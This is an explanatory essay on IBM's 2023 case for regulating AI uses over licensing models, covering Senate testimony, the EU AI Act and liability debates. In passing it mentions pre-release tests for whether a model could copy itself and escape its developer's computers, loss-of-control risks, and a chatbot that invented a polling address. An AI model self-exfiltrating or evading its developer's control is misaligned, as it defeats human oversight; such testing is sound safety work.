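# IBM's opposition to AI licensing and existential-risk framing in 2023

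## The proposals of 2023 and IBM's place in the debate

In 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, legislators in Washington and Brussels were working out how to regulate artificial intelligence, and the companies that build it lobbied for different approaches. IBM argued that governments should regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for riskier uses. It called this approach "precision regulation". It opposed government licences for AI developers and a pause in development, and asked legislators to prioritise present harms, such as bias in lending decisions, over speculative catastrophes.

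Two people made most of this case in public. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chairman and chief executive, had run the company since April 2020 and still held both titles when he signed *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026) in June 2026. Christina Montgomery, a vice president and IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, oversaw its privacy policies and compliance worldwide. She had previously been corporate secretary to the board of directors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing where she testified, also lists her seats on the US Chamber of Commerce's AI commission and on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President. She co-chaired IBM's AI Ethics Board, which reviews how the company and its clients use the technology.

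Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, took the same position. He told Seddiq, for *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, that IBM opposed any kind of licensing for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Gil did not think it right "to regulate the mathematics".

### What IBM opposed

Under a licensing regime, AI developers need a government permit to build or release certain models, and the government can revoke it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed such a regime to the Senate in May 2023. According to American Banker, he wanted a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Licensing depends on a threshold, an amount of computing power or a level of dangerous ability above which special rules begin. The threshold would normally be high enough to cover only frontier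 models, those at or near the most capable of their time.

IBM opposed licensing more firmly than it opposed a new agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery at the same hearing whether the United States should have an agency for the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." Later Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble new body alongside the existing regulators, and she said, "Oh, absolutely," tying her answer to regulating uses of AI and understanding emerging risks. Axios (2023) reported that by July the company had settled on recommending to the White House that the government empower "every agency to be an AI agency".

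The proposed pause came from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Montgomery and Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, rejected the idea in *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security* (2023). They wanted developers to keep working while putting ethics first, and governments to save their strongest controls for the uses most likely to harm society.

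IBM's third disagreement was over whether regulators should prioritize existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman was among the signatories. A policy built around that risk would start from what the most powerful future models might do. Montgomery said in the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors* (2023) that regulators had "far more important near-term issues" to address.

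Krishna doubted that AI would escape human control much more than he doubted that people might misuse it. Gordon and Murray (2023) reported in *Tech CEOs differ on AI* in October that he had ruled out an AI takeover "at least for the next few decades". That same month, he told Armitage (2023) of the *Sunday Times* that the use of AI for terrorism, bioterrorism or attacks on infrastructure was "a good topic to worry about".

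### A company that sold AI to other companies

IBM had no mass-market chatbot in 2023. In her written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), Montgomery called it "not a consumer-facing company" and described clients that used its tools to run supply chains, modernise electricity grids and protect financial networks from fraud. IBM had sold these tools under the Watson brand, named after the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. On 9 May 2023, one week before Montgomery testified, IBM announced Watson's successor, watsonx, a set of tools for companies to train, adapt and deploy their own models.

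Watsonx mattered to IBM, which critics had long faulted for coming late to AI and for making too little money from it. Krishna put watsonx bookings for the third quarter of 2023 in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and thought they could well reach a billion a year, according to Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails* (2023). Part of the sales pitch was restraint in using clients' data. Montgomery told the financial news site TheStreet, in the interview that the Tyler Morning Telegraph carried, that IBM did not train its models on a client's information unless the client asked.

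This business shaped how each kind of rule would affect IBM. Most of its customers were deployers, organisations that use AI systems, such as a bank that screens loan applications with one. Rules on risky uses would burden these customers heavily. IBM would carry some liability as the supplier, which Krishna accepted in an October interview with POLITICO, *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, though he expected the exposure to be limited, in part because IBM mainly built models for other companies. IBM also had a product to sell to customers facing such rules. Krishna's September policy statement first set out what Congress should do, then spent its second half recommending watsonx as a platform with governance built in "at every level". A licensing requirement for foundation models would instead apply to the companies that trained them, including IBM.

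IBM therefore had a commercial reason to prefer the rules it recommended, as did its rivals. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, described technology leaders as "lobbying hard to make sure the new rules work in their favor". But IBM had taken its position almost three years before ChatGPT came out, which counts against reading that position as a mere response to OpenAI's success.

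### The 2020 paper

The source is *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper from the IBM Policy Lab, a forum the company set up to develop policy proposals. The lab's two directors, Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels, wrote it. IBM released the paper on 21 January 2020, the day before Krishna's predecessor, Ginni Rometty, led a panel on AI at Davos.

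IBM was open about its tactics. In *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020), its head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, said that if companies refused regulation or waited, governments would be more likely to react to a scandal with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". Brody and Carville described the aim as a consensus on rules stricter than the industry might write itself but looser than governments might impose. They also noted that IBM's sales had shrunk for five consecutive quarters, and that leading this debate gave the company a chance to look like a technology leader again.

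Hagemann and Leclerc divided responsibility between "providers", who contribute research, tools or programming interfaces, and "owners", who train, manage or operate the models in commercial use. (The pair does not quite match the later terms developer and deployer, since an owner may also train the model.) Each organisation would first make a rough assessment of how much harm its system could do. The answer would depend on the intended use, on how far the system acts without a human, and on how heavily the end user relies on it. The greater the risk, the more demanding the paper's five "imperatives" would become:

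1. Designate a lead AI ethics official, who answers for the company's internal rules and for its risk assessments.
2. Apply different rules to different risks. A cursory appraisal is enough for a harmless application, while a high-risk one needs a detailed assessment that outsiders can audit and that the company keeps on file.
3. Disclose the AI. Companies tell consumers and businesses what a system is for, but need not reveal source code or trade secrets.
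4. Explain the AI. If a system's output could significantly affect someone, it should be able to show how it reached its conclusion, and the organisations behind it should keep records of their training and input data.
5. Test for bias, both before sale or deployment and afterwards, and correct what the tests find.

The second item is an early form of what IBM called an impact assessment in 2023, a documented test of how a system performs in a particular use and whom it could harm there.

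The paper leaves a good deal to voluntary action. On bias testing, Hagemann and Leclerc wanted to avoid "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". They preferred shared standards, with bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology convening the work, and suggested that governments give some liability protection to companies that certify to those standards. Montgomery went further in 2023, when she asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses. The paper also predates the models at issue in the later debate. Hagemann and Leclerc had in mind systems that make or inform decisions about people, and one of their few concrete examples is police use of facial recognition.

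To show public support, Hagemann and Leclerc cited a poll paid for by IBM, in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation of technology, and fewer than 10% in either region preferred "broad regulation". Support for regulating AI was 60% among Americans and 70% among Europeans. Morning Consult questioned 3,259 adults online in the United States and six European countries between 8 and 13 January 2020, and reported the results in *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020).

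The wording of the main question heavily influenced the poll's results. The question was about technology in general and did not mention AI. It described precision regulation as an approach that "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology" and broad regulation as one that "bans the use of the entire technology". Respondents could not choose a licence, a safety test for new models or anything else between a targeted rule and a ban, and 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans said they did not know. The poll is decent evidence that few people wanted to ban whole technologies, but it is almost no evidence of whether they preferred rules for uses or permits for developers, which was the choice Congress faced in 2023.

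Its questions about AI itself are more useful. Two-thirds of Americans and nearly three-quarters of Europeans backed measures such as risk assessments, bias testing before deployment, and telling people when a decision involves an AI system. Much of IBM's list therefore had solid support, though people who also wanted licences could have given the same answers.

### The events of 2023

The main public steps, all in 2023, were these:

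- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- 16 May: Altman, Montgomery and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, testify before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- 7 July: IBM warns the White House science office that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", as Axios reported.
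- 17 July: Krishna hosts Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, at IBM's Manhattan office and says "You must regulate use cases", a remark in Tech Brew's *Chuck Schumer seeks to understand AI before Congress regulates it*.
- 28 August: Krishna tells an Indian news agency that neither pausing nor licensing AI would be effective, in the Lokmat Times' *Regulate bad AI use cases, not whole tech* (2023).
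- 13 September: Krishna speaks against licensing at Schumer's closed-door forum for senators.
- September: IBM issues Krishna's policy statement, which rejects a licensing regime and warns of regulatory capture, the control of a regulator, or the shaping of its rules, by the companies it is meant to regulate.
- 30 October: President Biden signs an executive order on AI. Krishna welcomes it and recommends open innovation as the best answer to safety concerns, in ChannelDrive's *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.
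- 5 December: IBM and Meta, the owner of Facebook, launch the AI Alliance to promote an "open science" approach. In a post quoted in the Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, the IBM Policy Lab again rejects licensing.

Large companies disagreed about licensing. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, endorsed licences, while Google, like IBM, preferred to rely on the expertise of existing agencies. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed an oversight body that would audit certain AI systems before granting a licence, so Krishna was arguing against a current bipartisan proposal.

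Most of these people attended the September forum. The session was private, so Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, relied on one unnamed attendee for what was said. Each speaker had three minutes. Elon Musk and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised existential risk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg talked about open and closed models, and Krishna opposed licensing. The attendee also heard broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems.

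## Regulating uses or regulating models

Montgomery had already told the Senate in May that IBM wanted precision regulation instead of licences. In her written testimony, she argued that AI is "just a tool", like a wrench, which can help to assemble a desk or build an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes, she wrote, depend far more on what each is used for than on the wrench.

### Precision regulation as IBM put it to Congress

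She asked for four rules:

1. Different rules for different risks. A chatbot that recommends restaurants or drafts an email would face light rules. A system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment would face much stricter ones.
2. Clearly defined risks. The government would spell out which uses are inherently high-risk, so that developers and deployers know in advance what applies to them. The size of the possible harm and its likelihood would both count.
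3. Transparency. Consumers would know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a person instead. Developers would disclose technical information about a model's development and performance, and the data they trained it on.
4. Showing the impact. For higher-risk uses, companies would have to carry out impact assessments, including tests for bias, and attest that they had done so. Deployers of high-risk systems would keep monitoring and retesting them.

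Montgomery thought generative AI was pushing some people towards regulating AI "in a vacuum, rather than its application". She called this "a serious error" that would arbitrarily hinder innovation. She also thought rules on uses would last longer, because they still apply when the technology changes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, she told senators that "AI is not a shield" and that a company is already responsible if it discriminates in granting credit because it relied too heavily on an AI tool.

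IBM dealt with foundation models more directly in *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, a white paper that Montgomery cited in her testimony. She wrote it with Rossi and Joshua New, a senior fellow at the IBM Policy Lab. Their summary of the paper, *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, acknowledged that the models might cause harm "in new or unforeseen ways" and could make up plausible falsehoods. It still held that the best response was a risk-based framework "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". It also asked policymakers to promote transparency, stay flexible, study emerging risks and distinguish between kinds of business model. The last of these requests suited IBM, which had no consumer chatbot.

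One good reason to put duties on deployers is that they know more than developers about how a model is used. A bank knows who applies for its loans, what data it holds on them and what happens to the people it turns down. The developer of the underlying model may not even know that the bank uses it. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) supports IBM's position, arguing that benchmarks for foundation models mostly ignore how the model will be used and that a general score for fairness or toxicity can mean little in a particular setting. A regulator who tested only models would miss much of the harm that worried Montgomery.

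### Uses that nobody declares or foresees

Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a law could regulate only uses. She told Montgomery that someone can ask an AI system for a funny joke and then ask the same system for something like election fraud. She did not see how a rule about uses would distinguish between the two requests, and she moved on without waiting for an answer.

Montgomery had already suggested to Senator Chris Coons that any algorithm used in elections should come with disclosure of its data and performance. This would work for a campaign that buys election software, but it would do little about a person who writes false voting notices with a general chatbot, because that person has not deployed an election product and will not disclose anything. Chatbots can also mislead voters when no one intends it. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long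 lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address on Elm Street.

Booker objected to the list of high-risk uses itself. "We don't know all of them," he said. Marcus had described one example, Auto-GPT, which gave a model access to the internet and let it write source code. Outside programmers built it soon after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, which came about a month after the release of GPT-4. Marcus feared the consequences for cybersecurity. A list of uses drawn up that winter would probably have left Auto-GPT out. Auto-GPT is also a problem for Montgomery's opponents, because a safety test of GPT-4 before its release could easily have missed what other people would later attach to it. Marcus wanted review both before and after deployment.

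IBM could answer that legislators can add to the list. That works for many harms, because victims complain, courts award damages and legislators update the law, but it works poorly for a harm so large that the first case is already a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers weigh predictions as well as observed harms, and draw on modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Montgomery's second rule allows this, because it covers the magnitude of a harm as well as its likelihood. But regulators cannot use past cases to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened. They would have to estimate it partly from what the model can do, which they can learn only by testing the model.

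The wrench analogy also has problems. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, responded to a version that used a hammer. The institute argued that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens, and that limits on how companies develop and distribute a technology can reduce the damage from its misuse. The airplane example could also work against IBM. A foundation model is more like an engine than a wrench because it remains a working part of the finished product, and aviation regulators certify engines separately from aircraft.

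Regulating models does not require giving up rules on uses. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid dangerous capabilities or only harmful acts, Altman answered, "I think both."

### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer trains and releases a large model. A travel company uses it to recommend restaurants, a bank uses it to score loan applicants, and a malicious user asks it for help with a biological weapon. The table compares Montgomery's rules with those Altman proposed at the same hearing, which would require models above a threshold to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

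| Use | Montgomery's rules on uses | Altman's rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant recommendations | The travel company tells customers that they are dealing with an AI system. | No duty specific to this use. |
| Loan scoring | The bank assesses the system for bias and other harms and attests that it has done so. Once the system is running, the bank monitors and retests it. | No duty specific to this use. |
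| Help with a biological weapon | No deployer has a duty that fits. The criminal law applies to the user. | Before release, the developer tests whether the model could help to create biological agents, and independent experts audit the result. |

Montgomery's rules would also have the developer disclose the model's training data and performance, whatever anyone later did with it.

The loan case shows why tests of the model cannot replace rules on uses. A model could pass every weapons test and still treat applicants unfairly, perhaps because of the records the bank fed into it. A model below Altman's threshold would not face the tests at all.

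The third case is hard for a rule aimed at deployers, because it is unclear who the deployer is. The malicious user might type the request into the travel company's chatbot, but the company has a low-risk product and no reason to hire a biologist to test it. Or the user might go to a chatbot run by the developer, who is then also the deployer. A law on uses could apply to the developer, but only by ordering tests for a use that the developer neither offers nor wants, which would amount to testing the model itself. Or the user might download the model and run it on a private computer. Then the only deployer is the attacker, who would ignore any requirement to file an impact assessment.

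In every version, the developer can act before the request arrives by testing the model, training it to refuse, or declining to publish it for download. Altman told the senators that GPT-4 refused some harmful requests and that OpenAI monitored its service for large-scale misuse, though a developer can't monitor copies that people run themselves. IBM could reply that an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, which governments can control directly. The strength of that reply depends on how much a model adds to what the attacker could do without it.

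### IBM's support for some rules on models

IBM did not apply its own principle strictly. The disclosure Montgomery wanted from developers would regulate models rather than uses, because it applies before anyone knows the use and falls on the company that trained the model. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three concrete reforms, she began with transparency, which she explained as disclosure of the training data, the model and how it performs. This is defensible, since disclosure gives deployers the facts they need for their own assessments and does not restrict what a developer may build. Still, asking for disclosure means accepting that developers hold information about risk that nobody further down the supply chain can provide.

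In another example from the testimony, which Montgomery offered as proof of good governance, IBM had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and analysis products. She said its AI Ethics Board was central to the decision, and cited the risk "posed by the technology" and the public debate about its use. IBM withdrew the whole general-purpose line, although precision regulation would suggest continuing to sell the software for harmless uses and refusing dangerous ones. This was a company's choice about its own products rather than a law, but IBM had concluded in this case that separating good uses from bad ones was not enough.

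The White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023) describes the subject of Biden's October 2023 order as the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI, and the order did cover both development and use. It gave instructions to federal agencies and required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their purpose.

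Krishna supported the order anyway. He told CNBC that all regulation was bound to be imperfect and that no hundred-page document could capture such a young technology, but that safeguards were better than none. He did not, however, want companies to have to publish their proprietary methods. In his official statement, which ChannelDrive carried, he focused mainly on how the government itself uses AI, arguing that its "massive purchasing power can set the bar" for trustworthy systems. He also told reporters that IBM "proudly supports" the voluntary commitments, including security testing before release, that the White House had collected from AI companies (BigDATAwire, 2023).

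His support is compatible with his opposition to licences, because a developer that reported its results did not need permission to release the model. It is harder to reconcile with the advice not to regulate the technology itself. It also committed IBM to very little. The EU chose a cutoff ten times lower, and according to a commentary on Podbean, even that would cover only GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini among the models of the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

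Krishna has since accepted, in principle, US government scrutiny of AI models for national security risks, as long as officials reach their judgment "within a few days or a few weeks". He said this in an interview for Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*.

### The EU AI Act

Europe offers the best test of IBM's position because Montgomery had held it up as an example. She told Coons that the conception of the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, was "very consistent" with precision regulation, and she told Kennedy approvingly that it would outlaw some uses as too dangerous. That was a fair account of the original design. According to *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the drafters built the Act around AI systems in their context and made the providers of those systems chiefly accountable. After ChatGPT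 and similar products appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added parallel rules for "general-purpose" models, the Act's term for foundation models.

In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), issued that November, technology associations objected that the proposed rules for models ignored the complexity of the supply chain and broke with the Act's "technology neutral risk-based approach". This was IBM's argument almost word for word, but the statement is only indirect evidence of what IBM wanted because the signatories were associations.

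Lawmakers kept both sets of rules, which together cover the three uses. The restaurant chatbot must tell people that it is an AI system. Loan scoring counts as high-risk whichever model the bank chooses. The biological weapon falls under the Act's rules for developers, which require providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* lists risks to safety and a potential loss of control over the model among these. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

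The model rules also impose no obligations on most of IBM's customers. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that a model and a system built on it can have different providers, each with its own obligations. *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, from New Zealand's innovation agency, Callaghan Innovation, notes that deployers have no specific duties relating to the models they use. Even a bank that retrains a model on its own loan records will rarely become that model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

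The EU AI Act's arrangement is complicated, though. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts companies into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers to determine which obligations each one has. CERRE's researchers found that real supply chains are more fluid than the Act assumes. IBM's preference for a single framework based on uses has some merit here, since each extra layer of regulation gives companies another boundary to dispute.

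IBM did not make that argument when the European Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024. In a press release, IBM (2024) applauded the vote, and Montgomery praised "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" whose risk-based approach she said matched the company's own. She also offered customers IBM's compliance software. The release did not mention the duties on models. *Roadmap to AI compliance now a top priority*, an IBM article in the business magazine The European, came closer to giving a view of them. It described the additional evaluations that models such as GPT-4 would have to undergo, then the Act's timetable, and then called "this approach and framework appropriate". The article approved of the Act's approach as a whole and made no exception for the rules on models.

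The duties also apply to IBM. Its *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* names IBM's Granite as an example of a general-purpose model. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in ICTbusiness' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 for new models and will gain it in August 2027 for models that were already on the market.

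Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, and IBM was among the first 26 to do so, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. IBM signed the whole code, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list Meta, IBM's partner in the AI Alliance, as a signatory. Signing in full was a smaller concession than it appears, because the safety chapter matters only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. The chapters that apply to every signatory cover copyright and model documentation, and the documentation chapter is close to what Montgomery asked Congress in 2023 to require of developers.

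## Whether AI developers should need a licence

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a system that would require developers to get a permit before they release a model, which the EU AI Act does not require.

### OpenAI's proposal

Altman gave details of his licensing plan when Kennedy asked for concrete reforms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, tests before deployment would include checking whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. The auditors would work for neither the company nor the licensing agency.

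Altman offered Ossoff two ways to set the licensing threshold. Computing power would be the easiest measure, he said, although the government would have to lower the limit as better algorithms reduced the computing power developers needed. He preferred to define the dangerous capabilities themselves, which he thought harder but more accurate. His examples were helping to create new biological agents and changing people's beliefs or behaviour.

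Persuasion would make an awkward threshold for licensing because it might have covered chatbots that were already on the market. Altman told Hirono that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), not for what models could do at the time. Yet Marcus had already cited research in which conversations with opinionated language models changed users' views.

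Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. Altman wanted regulators to focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers. He did not propose exempting everyone else completely, because, as he told Senator Peter Welch, a smaller model can still do great harm.

Graham compared AI to nuclear power, saying that nobody can build a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an AI agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence.

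The comparison with nuclear reactors supports review before release, since no one can undo a serious accident. It is less useful for deciding what the regulator would check, because engineers can compare a reactor with established designs and known ways of failing, and in 2023 nobody had equally reliable tests for a large language model. Marcus preferred the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which suits this lack of tests better because the developer would have to argue that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would judge the case. Neither example deals with a model published for download, because the copies keep working after the government withdraws the developer's licence.

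Licensing can take account of how people use AI. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, which endorsed the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that September, describes a risk-based approach to "AI models and uses". A government could require permission for particular uses, as the FDA already does for some diagnostic software, and IBM's objection to regulating the technology itself would not apply to such a rule.

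### IBM's answers in May and September

Montgomery's answer on licences was less firm than her "I don't think so" on a new agency. Graham asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools. She started to explain what IBM thought the government should regulate, but he interrupted to say it was a simple question. "I think it comes back to—some of them, potentially, yes," she replied, and tried to return to the need to define risks.

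She may have meant licences for tools with especially risky uses, which precision regulation could allow. Her reply left room for some licences, though it hardly endorsed Altman's plan, and her later answer to Booker left room for a new agency. Within two months, IBM was warning the White House against licensing altogether.

Krishna's policy statement in September rested on three tenets:

1. Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms.
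2. Make AI creators and deployers accountable, not immune to liability.
3. Support open AI innovation, not an AI licensing regime.

Krishna wrote that a licensing regime would raise costs, hinder innovation, disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players". He wanted the government to support open development instead, for example by funding the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data. IBM still held this position in April 2025, when an IBM official in the Philippines repeated all three tenets, the Daily Tribune (2025) reported.

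### Costs, small developers and capture

Krishna bases his argument on the fact that much of the cost of a licence is fixed. If tests, audits and legal work cost $5 million, they would take up half of a $10 million development budget but only 0.5% of a $1 billion one. If every developer needed a licence, small companies and volunteer projects would suffer most, and the leading companies would face less competition.

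Altman's threshold would address much of this objection. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, shows how legislators might set one. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the bill would require any developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Only developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to pay for an annual independent audit. The developer with the $10 million budget would almost certainly fall below both the compute and the audit thresholds.

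A threshold does not help a challenger that is about to cross it. Such a company would face the full burden of licensing just as it began to compete with the leaders, who would already have their licences and the staff to keep them. A threshold also does not help a company that wants to publish a frontier model for anyone to download. The regulator could not recall the copies, so it would have good reason to be stricter with this company than with one that kept its model on its own servers. Krishna was probably right that licensing would seriously set back open models at the frontier. Whether that would be good or bad depends on how dangerous the models are.

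Regulatory capture is a separate problem from cost, because a regulator could exempt every small company and still come to see the industry as its largest members do. Marcus, who supported licensing, raised the danger at the May hearing when Welch asked about the perils of a new agency. He described rules that look strict, change little and keep out small players. Montgomery answered next and named a different peril, the failure to hold companies accountable for harms they were already causing. She did not mention capture, which Krishna made a main objection to licensing four months later.

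The hearing also showed in a small way how capture might start. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new regime. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Any regulator of frontier AI would need expertise concentrated in a few companies, and Blumenthal warned that those companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency without enough scientists of its own.

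The risk that companies will capture a licensing agency applies equally to the existing agencies that IBM preferred. A banking regulator's official who has to judge a bank's AI system also depends on experts, many of whom work for the companies that sell such systems. Hawley told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by those they regulate, but he still later proposed an oversight body with Blumenthal. Capture is a reason to give a regulator its own scientists, published criteria and outside scrutiny. It counts against licensing in particular only because a permit is more valuable to a company than a favourable guideline, which gives the company more reason to lobby for it.

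One can also reject licences without accepting IBM's alternative. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, as IBM did, but concludes that AI needs technical and behavioural standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them.

Both companies had something to gain. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and Altman told senators that he wanted to build on the standards it had developed. Rules modelled on OpenAI's own practice would be a small burden for it and a much larger one for a new rival. But Altman was also asking for an agency that could shut his company down. He saw some benefit in having few leading developers, because the government would have fewer to watch, while IBM considered this concentration the harm to avoid.

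IBM's own models would probably not have needed a licence in 2023, since even the EU's lower threshold would have covered only one or two models, both from other companies. IBM had more to lose if open models became scarce, because it sold tools and services for using models, and good free models made those tools more useful. Meta, its partner in the AI Alliance, published large models for download and was among the few open developers likely to reach a frontier threshold. The alliance therefore brought together companies with a shared reason to oppose licensing, although the universities and smaller developers that use open models had their own reasons.

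### Agencies and courts instead of a licence

Without licences, AI would have to be regulated in some other way. Montgomery told Coons that existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and that waiting for a new agency might delay action on present risks. Coons replied that those regulators were "under resourced" and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, answering "Absolutely" and then "Correct."

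This concession does not defeat IBM's position, because Congress could give the agencies money and powers, which is a fair reading of IBM's later advice to make every agency an AI agency. But the concession does mean that the existing system was not sufficient. Even with more money and powers, the agencies would still be divided by sector. A banking regulator can examine a loan system, but it has no particular reason to examine a general model that no bank has yet used. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, her written answers to the senators on 5 June, Montgomery (2023) asked for a way to identify harms that existing agencies could not remedy, but she did not say who should fill the gaps.

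Hawley had suggested relying on the courts, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He wanted Congress to create a private right of action, which lets harmed individuals sue under a statute themselves. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more, and that courts would struggle with a harm such as mass misinformation, where no single false message does much damage.

Montgomery had suggested a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Blumenthal then suggested to her that this fitted the idea of a private right of action, and she answered, "Yes, that's exactly right." In written answers three weeks later, she recommended enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action".

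Montgomery may have meant only to confirm the duty of care, since she went straight on to say that AI is not a shield. A duty of care can exist without a new right to sue, because people can already bring negligence claims under the common law, which judges develop case by case. She wrote that the common law would settle most questions about AI and that no new liability framework was needed. IBM did not support Hawley's proposal, though a senator who had heard only her spoken answer would have expected it to.

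In her written answers, Montgomery said she wanted federal law to override state laws addressing similar concerns. Negligence in the United States is mostly state law, so a broad override could remove the claims she was relying on. She did not say how far the override should go.

IBM was clearer about Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Montgomery did not want that protection extended to AI, and told Graham that IBM had long favoured making it conditional on reasonable care for platforms too. This was an easy position for IBM to take because, as Montgomery pointed out, it was not a platform company. Altman did not claim the protection for OpenAI either.

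Krishna put more weight on liability than Montgomery had. In *IBM CEO*, his October interview with POLITICO, he called on Washington to hold developers liable for flaws that cause real-world harm, and argued that people take more responsibility for what they create when they are legally liable for it. In his September statement, which Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* carried, he had said that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud, for example, should answer for the harm. This doesn't strictly contradict the June answers if existing law already makes such a developer liable, but in asking Washington to act, Krishna sounded as though he wanted more than the law already provided.

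Liability has an advantage over licensing because the government does not need to know in advance which tests a safe model should pass. A company that must pay for the harm its mistakes cause has a reason to look for them. That reason weakens when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, since it cannot pay more than that, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

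Licensing and liability can also work together, as long as a licence does not become a defence in court. In November, the British trade association techUK (2023) published an article warning governments not to grant "broad exemptions from liability through licensing regimes". Krishna's second tenet is consistent with this warning.

### From state laws to federal approval

By October 2025 Krishna was asking for less new regulation. Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025) records that he still favoured federal legislation and regretted that Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to halt state AI laws had failed. But when the interviewers asked which rules the federal government should impose, he pointed to existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection. He did not mention the impact assessments Montgomery had requested in 2023.

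California came close to licensing in 2024. A bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to assess the risks of powerful models and add safeguards, subject to outside audits, before release. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure and incident reports, and neither requires a licence.

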